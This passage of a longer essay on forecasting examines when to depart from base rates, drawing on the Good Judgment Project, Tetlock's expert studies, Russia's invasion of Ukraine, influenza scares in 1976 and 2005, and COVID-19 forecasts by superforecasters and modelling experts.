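Demand planners and economists usually adjust a forecast that a computer has already produced. Geopolitical forecasters, who are asked whether a president will lose power or a border will change, have to find a baseline first. From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), ran four tournaments of about nine months each to test how well people can answer such questions. Five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities on political and economic questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, let them choose which of each year's 100 to 150 questions to answer, and scored them on the version of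 the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), most tournament questions were about events between a month and a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%. The tournaments are therefore a poor guide to events with very low base rates, where a forecaster can appear accurate for decades by always forecasting the base rate.

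### Training forecasters to use base rates

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course that took less than an hour. In the first year, 119 forecasters studied probabilistic reasoning, which included finding comparison classes (the project's name for reference classes) and calculating base rates. Another 113 took scenario training, in which they learned to question assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine best and worst cases. A control group of 152 had no training. The probabilistic reasoning group's Brier scores were 10% better than the control group's, and the scenario group's were 11% better. The project then merged the two courses, and trained forecasters beat the controls by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years.

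Because the assignment was random, the training very probably caused the improvement. It is less clear that the lessons on base rates did, since the scenario course worked just as well and its outline has no lesson on base rates. In some years trained forecasters also revised their answers more often, which was associated with better accuracy regardless of what they had learned.

By the fourth year the course taught ten principles, and whenever trained forecasters explained a forecast, the project asked them to tick the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy. Two principles, post-mortems and "other perspectives", were significantly linked to worse accuracy. Post-mortems probably show this link because people write them after bad forecasts. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*,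 Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues describe "other perspectives" as looking for blind spots, such as revolutions and new technologies, that upset expectations.

Of the ten boxes, that one comes closest to the claim that things are different now, so its link to worse forecasts is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. Forecasters may have ticked it for any outside opinion they had read, and a neighbouring box for wildcards and "black swans" had no significant link to accuracy.

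Karvetski and colleagues distrusted the ticked boxes because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgment, so they trained a program to estimate from an explanation's wording whether it used a comparison class. One of their examples is a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong-un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, and only this second explanation contains anything that could become a base rate.

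The program's scores correlated with accuracy at .18 among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament and at .32 in the Good Judgment Project's data, so they account for about 3% and 10% of the variance in accuracy. Some of that may reflect effort, because people who wrote longer explanations also scored higher on comparison classes, although length alone predicted accuracy less well. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment data, the scores correlated with accuracy about twice as strongly as the ticked boxes did (.33 against .15).

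These studies show that consulting a base rate is associated with accuracy, but they do not measure whether adjusting away from it helped. If two forecasters both write that governments of a certain kind fall in 10% of years, and one answers 10% while the other answers 40%, the program would score them alike because both used a comparison class. To judge the adjustment, a researcher needs each forecaster's starting base rate, the final forecast and the outcome, and these studies analysed only the last two.

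Beck cites the link between using base rates and accuracy as a reason to be very careful about departing far from a base rate. That doesn't follow, because the same link would appear if the best forecasters looked up a base rate and then moved a long way from it. Kokotajlo goes further, writing that people call the situation in a country like Syria unprecedented, say that historical averages will be useless, and turn out to be wrong. He may be right, but the training experiment can't show that.

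### Experts against simple formulas

Tetlock's earlier project, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), comes closer to the question because it compared experts' forecasts from the late 1980s onwards with the predictions of simple formulas. According to Kokotajlo, formulas that extended each case's recent trend beat every group of experts. More elaborate statistical models did better still, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes their lead over the experts as vast. Tetlock later put it more mildly, writing that experts had trouble beating the extrapolation of base rates on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

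The break-even rule implies that if experts have a higher mean squared error than a formula, the gaps between their forecasts and the formula's must have a scale factor below 1/2, even if the experts never looked at the formula. Their departures from "the recent past will continue" were therefore too large, or in the wrong direction too often, to reduce their error.

Kokotajlo takes the success of trend extrapolation as strong evidence for the outside view, though Kahneman and Lovallo considered extrapolation part of the inside view. Its success is evidence against experts who predict that a trend will break, but it is much weaker evidence for forecasting by counting past cases.

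Collins concludes that political observers who know the base rates should simply predict the most common outcome. That is bad advice for anyone giving probabilities. If an outcome happens 70% of the time, always forecasting 100% gives a worse average Brier score (0.30) than always forecasting 70% (0.21).

A later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), found forecasters who did beat the base rate. The researchers scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Within 25 years, the event in question happened in 12% of the nuclear cases and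 23% of the border cases.

The baseline had an unfair advantage because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The Brier scores below use a 0-to-1 scale and are averaged over all three periods. The last column shows the score from using the overall frequency as the forecast for every question.

| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | Overall frequency |
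| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Everyone beat the baseline. Experts beat it by a wide margin on proliferation, but expertise did not improve forecasts about borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that proliferation is technical enough that a well-read outsider could miss important facts, and that borders are not.

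The baseline was easier to beat than it looks, even with the benefit of hindsight, because it gave Sweden and Pakistan the same probability of acquiring nuclear weapons. Anyone who followed the news in 1988 could improve on it by lowering Sweden's probability and raising Pakistan's. Such adjustments rest on lasting differences between countries, whereas a claim that things are different now usually concerns the overall level of risk. The forecasters were worse at judging that level. Their forecasts of proliferation were too high on average, and their five-year forecasts of border changes were too low. The nuclear results also depend on just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), though the experts kept their lead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb too.

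In the 1997 questionnaire, forecasters had to say whether world politics was going through a transformation that made the old rules of power irrelevant, or would go on as before. Those who leaned towards a transformation gave higher chances of nuclear war over the next 10 and 25 years, which surprised Tetlock and colleagues. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the higher estimates scored worse. But this result rests on one non-event and 34 people. The researchers point out that a nuclear war would have reversed the ranking and ruined the scores of the proliferation experts, who had put the ten-year risk at 5%, compared with 13% among non-experts.

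### Revising a forecast as news arrives

Tournament forecasters can change their answers until a question closes, and each change is an adjustment from a known baseline, their own earlier forecast. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 Good Judgment forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions. The average person made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points each time they changed their answer. Superforecasters, in a separate sample, made five and moved by 11 points. People who made small, frequent changes had a Brier score of 0.29 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent ones.

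Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should adjust less by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes raised the Brier score of the final forecasts, where lower is better, by as much as 4%. Enlarging the changes by 20 to 30% lowered it by 0.3%. People who made small changes were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Atanasov and colleagues warn that merely telling people to make small changes would probably not help.

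This calculation nearly measures a scale factor, because multiplying every change by the same number also multiplies the distance between a person's first and last forecasts by that number (unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%). The best multiplier was a little above 1, so these adjustments were useful but very slightly too small. By contrast, halving demand planners' increases improved their forecasts.

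Much of the difference is probably due to timing. By their last forecast, forecasters had weeks of news that was unavailable when they made their first, much as McNees's economists could look up interest rates that their models lacked. The first forecast may also have already included a bad adjustment. If someone ignored a base rate of 5% and started at 40%, a later move down to 20% counts as a successful update, even though the person would have done better to start at 5% and stay there.

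A second measure in the same paper suggests overreaction. Forecasts moved too much on average given how uncertain they were at the start, and only people who made small changes moved about the right amount. Both findings can be true because a forecaster can overreact to each piece of news and still finish too close to the first guess. For example, a forecaster who goes from 30% to 60%, down to 25% and up to 45% has moved 85 points in total but ends only 15 points from the start.

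The results also seem to conflict with Fildes and colleagues' finding that planners' larger adjustments were more often in the right direction, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Fildes and colleagues compared large adjustments with small ones, while the tournament study compared people who usually make large changes with people who usually make small ones. A good forecaster can make few large changes and still be right to make them. Atanasov and colleagues instead suggest that people trust their own earlier forecasts more sensibly than they trust a computer's, and that planners make small changes partly to look attentive.

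### Telling language models to start from a base rate

A researcher can give a language model the same question with and without an instruction, which is hard to do with people. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts this way in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, they asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and then told it to adjust for the circumstances of the case.

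The base-rate prompt improved the Brier score by 0.011, from a typical level of about 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, this gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In a simpler analysis, the gain was 0.016 and statistically significant. A prompt that asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur did about as well. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way made their scores clearly worse, by 0.030, even though Bayes' rule is the textbook method for adjusting a base rate. Combining the base-rate prompt with an instruction to reason step by step produced no gain in the main analysis.

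Like the studies of people, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the base rate from the effect of the adjustment, because the prompt asked for both together. Researchers could isolate the effect of the adjustment by asking a model for the base rate first and the adjusted forecast second, and scoring each.

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come automatically from economic, conflict and other data series, and the institute thinks models have an advantage on these because they reward looking up data and establishing base rates. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern novel,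 one-off events. A system from Cassi AI was the first to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions as well. The comparison extrapolates from superforecasts collected in 2024. It suggests that AI systems can now forecast unusual events skillfully too, but an overall score doesn't show how much any system gained by moving away from a base rate.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

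Forecasters who stayed near the base rate would have done badly on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine in only one of the 30 years from 1992 to 2021, when it seized Crimea in 2014. The rule of succession gives a probability of 2 in 32, or about 6%, for the following year. Including the 2008 invasion of Georgia raises this to 9% for a Russian attack on either neighbour.

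The reasons for a higher forecast were public by early December. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on 10 December with a summary of them. American intelligence believed Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. It estimated 70,000 were already at the border, and Ukrainian officials put the number above 90,000. Vladimir Putin had reportedly just demanded guarantees about NATO expansion.

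The Metaculus community's probability of a Russian invasion in 2022 rose steadily, according to the forecasting platform's *Ukraine Conflict*. The table compares those forecasts with the 6% baseline and gives the score each earned after Russia invaded.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score (0 to 1) | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6% | 0.88 | 2.81 |
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 | 1.05 |
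| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The December adjustment, made more than two months before the invasion, halved the Brier score. It was also a fairly safe bet at the time, because moving from 6% to 35% improves the expected Brier score if the true chance of war is above 20.5%.

When an event happens, even perfectly judged forecasts have to rise towards 100% by the end, so the steady climb doesn't prove that forecasters reacted too slowly. Their forecasts would have drifted down if Putin had sent the troops home.

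Judging the adjustment by its success on Ukraine leaves out similar crises that did not end in war. Suppose forecasters raise their probability of war from 6% to 65% at every military build-up of this kind. If war follows in four out of ten cases, their average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.30, compared with 0.36 for someone who always says 6%. If war follows in three out of ten, the scores are 0.33 and 0.27. The adjustment beats the base rate only if more than about 35% of such build-ups end in war.

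### Beck's rule

Beck's test is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. When in doubt, Beck would keep the base rate, because it reflects causes that a forecaster looking at the details of one case may miss. Ukraine easily meets the test. Tens of thousands of troops at a border are expensive to move, visible from space, and obviously bear on whether an invasion is possible. In those respects they resemble Professor X's cast.

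Massed troops differ from a cast on a broken leg in that troops can go home. Russia had also massed forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without launching a new invasion, and a forecaster could have argued then that conditions had changed dramatically. A rule of adjusting for dramatic changes therefore gives no way to distinguish that build-up in advance from the one before the 2022 invasion. The reported invasion plans and the demands about NATO might have distinguished them, but a forecaster would need to estimate how often such plans and demands precede a war.

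The rule also doesn't specify how far to move. Shortly before the invasion, *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* reported a median forecast of 79% on Metaculus, while the platform's combined prediction from the same crowd was 65%. Nearly everyone agreed that 6% was out of date, but their answers still varied widely.

The rule works as a warning against casual departures from the base rate. In *Expert Political Judgment*, experts' departures from simple extrapolation did more harm than good. But the rule is too strict for the proliferation forecasts, where experts improved on the base rate largely by knowing which countries had weapons programmes. Some of those programmes were years old, so knowing about them was useful even if nothing had changed.

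Beck also suggests switching to a more representative reference class when conditions change, which would have been more helpful for Ukraine than the test itself. Instead of counting ordinary years, a forecaster in December 2021 could have listed past cases in which a state massed an invasion force on a neighbour's border while making demands it was unlikely to win by negotiation. The list would have been short, and people would have disagreed about what belonged on it. But it would have provided a base rate, and it would have included the spring 2021 buildup, which did not lead to an invasion.

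## Pandemic warnings: influenza in 1976 and 2005, COVID-19 in 2020

CIDRAP's *A severe pandemic is not overdue*, a briefing from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre, counts nine influenza pandemics in the past 300 years, which gives a rough base rate of 3% a year. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.7 pandemics per century. Even if the rate were exactly three per century and pandemics struck independently, about one century in five would have no more than one, and nearly one in five would have five or more. A long quiet spell or a sudden cluster is therefore weak evidence that the risk has changed.

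Officials usually have to respond to a warning about one particular virus rather than to the yearly figure. The warning comes with reasons to think this virus is unlike earlier ones that did not cause pandemics. In 1976 the US government acted on such a warning, and no pandemic came. In 2005 experts worried about bird flu, but it did not cause a pandemic in the years they were asked about. In early 2020 some of the world's best forecasters gave too little weight to a warning about COVID-19 that turned out to be right.

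### Swine flu in 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the episode for the government, told WNYC Studios that the cause was a swine flu virus of the same type as the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic.

That resemblance was the argument for setting the ordinary base rate aside. People have little immunity to a virus unlike those in recent circulation, and the best-known precedent for this one was the worst influenza pandemic on record. But that precedent was a reference class of only one case. A more useful class would have been every time a new influenza virus infected a cluster of people, including the times that led to nothing. Nobody could count these reliably, because a small cluster that dies out usually escapes notice.

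The government set out to vaccinate nearly every American. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and that the disease never reappeared. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in early 1977, recalls in the book's introduction that officials had withheld the remaining vaccine after vaccination was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses its victims and sometimes kills them.

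Vaccination began in the autumn, more than six months after the outbreak, and the months without new cases were a reason to move back towards the base rate. How far to move depended on how likely a pandemic virus was to have caused more outbreaks by then. Suppose an official had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in February, and thought that a virus capable of causing one had an 80% chance of producing outbreaks elsewhere by autumn. If none appeared, Bayes' rule would cut the 10% to about 2%. But influenza usually fades in summer, so the official might have put the chance of outbreaks by autumn at only 40%, and the estimate would then have fallen only to about 6%.

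Judging whether the campaign was a mistake takes more than a forecast of 2% or 6%. If a precaution costs a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent in a pandemic, it is worth taking whenever the chance of a pandemic exceeds 2%. Officials could therefore have thought a pandemic unlikely and still have been right to order vaccine. Injecting it was a separate decision with different risks. A side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 will strike about 400 people out of 40 million, whether or not the virus comes back. Storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared would have avoided that harm, but vaccination would have started later if the virus had returned.

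### Bird flu in 2005

By 2005 the worry was H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infected people but rarely spread between them. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts in related fields at a meeting on pandemic influenza. The median medical expert thought there was about a 15% chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years, and almost no chance of having adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs if it did. Fischhoff told Carnegie Mellon Today that the medical experts' estimates suggested "a bigger risk than anything else we are facing".

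A base rate of 3% a year implies about a 9% chance of an influenza pandemic of any kind in three years. The base rate for H5N1 alone should be lower, because other influenza viruses can also cause pandemics. If H5N1 accounted for half of the total risk, its base rate over three years would be a little over 4%, and the experts' estimate was more than three times that.

The three years passed without efficient spread between people. On a 0-to-1 scale, a forecast of 15% then earns a Brier score of 0.0225, against 0.002 for a forecast of about 4%, so the experts' higher forecast worsened their score very little. It is a bit unfair to call their answer a false alarm, because a 15% forecast implies an 85% chance that such spread won't occur.

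The next influenza pandemic came in 2009, from an H1N1 virus. Planners can use the long-run frequency of pandemics without guessing which virus will cause the next one, so they have good reason to keep considering that frequency while they watch one alarming strain.

### What people knew in January and February 2020

Most people first compared the new coronavirus to SARS, a related virus that killed 774 people in 2002–03 before health authorities stopped it. MERS, another coronavirus, had also caused deadly outbreaks without becoming a pandemic. A forecaster who used these two as the reference class had reason to expect a frightening but limited outbreak.

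The class was too small to justify much confidence. Under the rule of succession, no pandemics in two cases gives a 1 in 4 chance of a pandemic in the third. *A failure of prediction*, an essay written after the virus had spread, argues that the class was also badly chosen. It contrasts the one success, against SARS, with the failure to control almost any other respiratory virus that passes easily between people. Someone who counted those viruses would have started from a high probability of the virus spreading widely and needed a special reason to expect containment.

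Direct measurements were also available within weeks. On 25 January, Imperial College London estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others, according to *experts shmexperts* (2020), a Windows on Theory blog post that reconstructs what people said at the time. To shrink such an outbreak, controls must prevent more than 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62%, of transmission.

Isolating known patients could not achieve this if most cases went undetected. According to *A failure of prediction*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said on 4 February that his team thought only one case in four was being detected outside China, and one in ten inside it. Even if officials outside China had isolated every detected patient before that person infected anyone, each infected person would still have infected 0.75 × 2.6, or 1.95, others on average, assuming undetected patients were just as infectious. Spread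 without symptoms made detection harder, because people who feel well don't seek tests. Finding and isolating patients had worked against SARS because most became infectious after they were visibly ill.

Some epidemiologists thought a global pandemic was likely. Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19*, from mid-February 2020, quotes one at Harvard who expected it to infect 40% to 70% of people worldwide if it came.

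### What the doubling times implied

If a count grows from N₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it will be

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

On 28 January 2020, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open opened the question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*. The question was about the number of cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March, and the highest of its five answers was "more than 200,000". The count on 27 January was 2,798, so it had to multiply by about 71, or double 6.2 times, to reach 200,000. It would get there in the remaining 53 days if it doubled every 8.6 days on average.

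Windows on Theory puts the count at about 10,000 by the end of January, which implies a doubling time of roughly 2.2 days. Even if growth had slowed to about a quarter of that rate, on average, the count would still have passed 200,000. It would have reached about 110,000 with an average doubling time of ten days, and about 32,000 with fifteen. Growth had to stop almost immediately for the outbreak to end up the size of SARS, which infected about 8,000 people.

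Case counts can rise because laboratories are testing more, so reported deaths are a useful check. The death figures come from Windows on Theory and two other Good Judgment Open questions, one on when deaths would pass the SARS total (2020) and one titled *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020).

| Period | Reported deaths | Approximate doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
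| 27 to 31 January | 80 to 213 | 3 days |
| 31 January to 9 February | 213 to more than 774 | 5 days |
| 9 to 19 February | more than 774 to 2,009 | 7 days or slightly more |
| 19 February to 15 March | 2,009 to more than 5,500 | 17 days |

COVID-19 deaths passed the SARS total on 9 February. SARS was the best-known contained outbreak, and once its death toll was no longer a plausible ceiling, it made little sense to keep forecasts near it. The question on total deaths opened twelve days later, with "more than 5,500" as its highest answer option for 1 June. The count passed 5,500 eleven weeks before that date.

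But the table also shows growth slowing sharply. The world totals combined China's epidemic, which was slowing under severe restrictions, with small, fast-growing outbreaks in South Korea, Iran and Europe. A forecaster who looked only at those totals could reasonably have thought in late February that the outbreak was ending.

Treating China and the rest of the world separately changes the forecast. If China levels off at 80,000 cases and the rest of the world has 1,000 on 20 February, which are round numbers close to the official counts, the world total a month later depends on how fast cases grow outside China.

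| Doubling time outside China | World total on 20 March |
| --- | --- |
| 3 days | 893,000 |
| 4 days | 232,000 |
| 5 days | 136,000 |
| 7 days | 98,000 |
| 10 days | 87,000 |

The total would pass 200,000 if cases outside China doubled every 4.2 days or faster. In late January, China's reported cases and deaths had both doubled faster than that. Other countries might have reacted sooner, so slower growth was also quite possible. Someone who saw a 25% chance of doubling that fast should have given about the same chance of more than 200,000 cases.

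### The superforecasters' 3%

According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, a group of superforecasters put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at 3% on 20 February and still saw no reason to change it two weeks later. *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a regular report on their predictions by the consultancy Eurasia Group, is consistent with this. The probability the superforecasters gave to a total between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked at 96% in early March and had fallen to 86% by 13 March, when they gave 13% to anything higher. The WHO count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

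The early-March forecast is harder to defend than the February one. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020) gives 9,170 cases outside China on 2 March. If there had been about 1,000 on 20 February, cases outside China were doubling every 3.4 days. With 18 days left, the world total would still pass 200,000 if those cases doubled at least every 4.9 days. A forecaster who was 96% sure that the total would be between 100,000 and 200,000 was almost certain that growth outside China would soon slow considerably.

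Even the 13% looks low in hindsight and was probably too low at the time. Eurasia Group reported 125,288 cases on 12 March, up about 7,000 in a day, after a rise of 5,000 the day before. Adding 7,000 a day would have brought the total to about 181,000 by 20 March. Growth at a constant daily percentage would have brought it to about 198,000, and the percentage was rising. Eurasia Group noted that the total could easily pass 200,000 if new cases rose more steeply.

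Commentators have called this forecast both a success and a failure. In June, Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, listed the prediction of 100,000 to 200,000 cases among the superforecasters' successes, since the count reached 200,000 only a day before the deadline. The Winton Centre thought the 3% they gave to the top answer "should humble us all". Law has a point that the miss was small, about a day or two of growth. If the top answer had begun at 250,000, the same beliefs would have scored very well. But the superforecasters knew where the boundary was and were still nearly certain that the count would stay below it. When the event happens, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.94 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, and a forecast of 25% gets 0.56.

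Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) argues that the pandemic must have been very hard to predict, since superforecasters missed its scale and the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. On this view, journalists and officials failed because they waited for proof, when even a 10% chance of a worldwide disaster should have made headlines and prompted preparation.

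The argument about preparation is sound, and could also justify ordering vaccine in 1976, but it doesn't excuse the 3% estimate. *A failure of prediction* lists ten ways the virus could have escaped control, such as spread before symptoms or an unnoticed outbreak in a country with few laboratories, and its author recalls giving about an 80% chance of wide spread. If each of ten independent routes had only a 15% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The routes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and the author admits leaving out a similar list of ways the virus might have failed to spread. The author also published the 80% estimate only after the outcome was known. Still, the routes would have to overlap a great deal to bring 80% down to 3%.

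### When growth data mislead

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, people who extrapolated growth overshot badly. According to Slate Star Codex, the US Centers for Disease Control predicted that there could be a million cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. A review of published Ebola forecasts, which Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter describe in their study of COVID-19 predictions, found that only 37% came within 50% of the true number of deaths. Of seven "best case" scenarios, four still predicted more deaths than occurred.

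Exponential growth always ends, so it makes sense to trust an exponential curve over a reference class only when nothing is likely to stop the growth before the forecast date. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are visibly ill, so communities could see whom to isolate. In February 2020, most COVID-19 cases outside China were probably going undetected, and few governments had imposed restrictions strict enough to compensate. Other people can check facts like these and work out their effect on transmission, which makes them closer to Professor X's cast than to a vague sense that a virus is new.

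### Surveys of experts

Specialists in infectious disease also underestimated the early growth. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of American modelling experts, run from 18 February to 11 May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probability distributions into a single forecast, known as a linear pool.

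In the first four surveys, the combined forecast of reported US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. Over the next nine, the average error was 2.5%. The early forecasts could have been that low even if the experts adjusted in the right direction from a no-change forecast. For example, if cases rose from 1,000 on Monday to 5,000 on Sunday, a forecast of 2,450 would be 51% too low. The experts would have added 1,450 cases when they needed to add 4,000, so their adjustment should have been about 2.8 times as large. Demand planners, by contrast, often raised their forecasts too far.

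The combined forecasts expressed plenty of uncertainty. All 13 weekly 90% ranges contained the true number. The central estimates of US deaths by the end of 2020 ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The reported total was higher, at 336,802, but every range contained that too. On 16 March, when many people still hoped for a short disruption, the experts gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths.

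Individual experts were more confident than the group. According to the online magazine UnHerd, 18 of them predicted on 16–17 March how many US cases there would be on 29 March, and their average guess was 20,000. The actual number was 122,653, which only three had included in their range. Averaging people's distributions gives a wide range when they disagree, which may be the main reason the combined forecasts did well.

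Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Everyone predicted four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

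| Quantity by 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% |

Only the death count is a direct record; the others are estimates. Still, members of the public seem to have expected the disease to be much deadlier than it was and to infect far fewer people. The experts had a fair idea of how deadly it was in Britain but underestimated how far it would spread, partly because a second wave arrived in the autumn. If both groups' ranges had been as reliable as they thought, an average of three of each person's four ranges would have contained the outcome. The actual average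 was 1.8 for experts and 0.5 for the public. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from mid-March in which the median prediction for deaths by the end of the year was passed after 16 days.

Neither survey recorded what the experts would have predicted from past outbreaks alone, so we can't calculate a scale factor. Some specialists warned early that a pandemic was likely, but when researchers asked larger groups of them for numbers, the central estimates of cases and deaths were usually too low. This weakens one argument about the superforecasters, that specialists saw the pandemic coming and only amateurs were fooled.

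### Reopening

Two months into the crisis, many people had moved to the other extreme and doubted that anything familiar would resume in 2020. In April, the American infectious disease official Anthony Fauci implied that there might be no baseball or American football season that year. One analyst predicted that Disney World might stay closed until 2021. Disney World's main park reopened on 11 July, and baseball returned on 23 July.

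Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), a review by the company that employs the superforecasters, scores their forecasts on nine such reopening questions. On the 0-to-2 scale, they scored 0.007 on the sports question and 0.043 on Disney World. In their comments, the forecasters cited the money at stake, Florida's relaxed politics, and places that had already reopened, including Disney's park in Shanghai and baseball in South Korea. These earlier reopenings formed a reference class that was only weeks old but far more useful than anything from before the pandemic.

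The company chose the nine questions from more than 40 it had asked about COVID-19, and left out the one on the February case count, so the review doesn't measure how well the superforecasters did overall. Their one poor score was on when spectators would next attend a match in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league. They had favoured the right answer since early July, but moved away from it in mid-August, after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return and health ministers extended the ban to the end of October. Responding to a statement from the head of government was sensible, but it made the forecast worse. Limited crowds were back by 19 September, and the superforecasters scored about 0.30 on the question.

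### Trends, turning points and the Forecast Hub

In *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (Conversations with Tyler, 2020), an interview recorded on 26 March 2020, Tetlock says that simple extrapolation was doing well in a small COVID-19 tournament he was running. He adds that the skill lies in knowing when to depart from the trend.

A month later, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville gave an example of departing from a trend without a reason. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020), he recalls that some infectious disease experts gave a 5% or 10% chance to a number of positive tests that would have required daily positives to fall from about 25,000 to about 2,000 within a week. He put the chance at practically zero. Good forecasters, he says, fitted an exponential curve, since little else could matter over a week. The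 experts knew much more about viruses than he did, but nothing they knew suggested a sudden stop.

From May 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many modelling teams, published a no-change baseline alongside them. The Hub based the range of uncertainty around that baseline on past week-to-week changes, as *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* explains. It also combined the teams' models into an ensemble. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes the four-week version, which took the median of all the models' forecasts at each level of probability so that one extreme model had little effect on the result.

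The main ensemble at first predicted cases up to four weeks ahead. In September 2021 the Hub cut this to one week because the longer forecasts were unreliable. It kept forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days ahead and deaths to four weeks. Deaths are easier to predict because they follow infections by several weeks, so many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. Cases three weeks from now depend on infections that haven't happened yet and on how people behave in the meantime.

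Much of the forecast error comes at turning points. In an invented wave, weekly cases are 100, 200, 400, 400, 200 and 100. From the second week on, one forecaster predicts no change each week, and another predicts that the latest weekly growth rate will continue.

| Latest two weeks | Next week | No-change forecast | Trend forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 200, 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
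| 400, 400 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 400, 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The trend forecast is exactly right in two of the four weeks, and the no-change forecast in one. But the trend's total squared error is 200,000, against 90,000 for no change, mostly because of a single miss at the peak. If we treat the trend as an adjustment from no change, its scale factor is about 0.24, well below the break-even point of 1/2. The trend's disadvantage grows at longer horizons. When cases have just risen from 200 to 400, the trend forecast for two weeks later is 1,600, but the outcome is 200.

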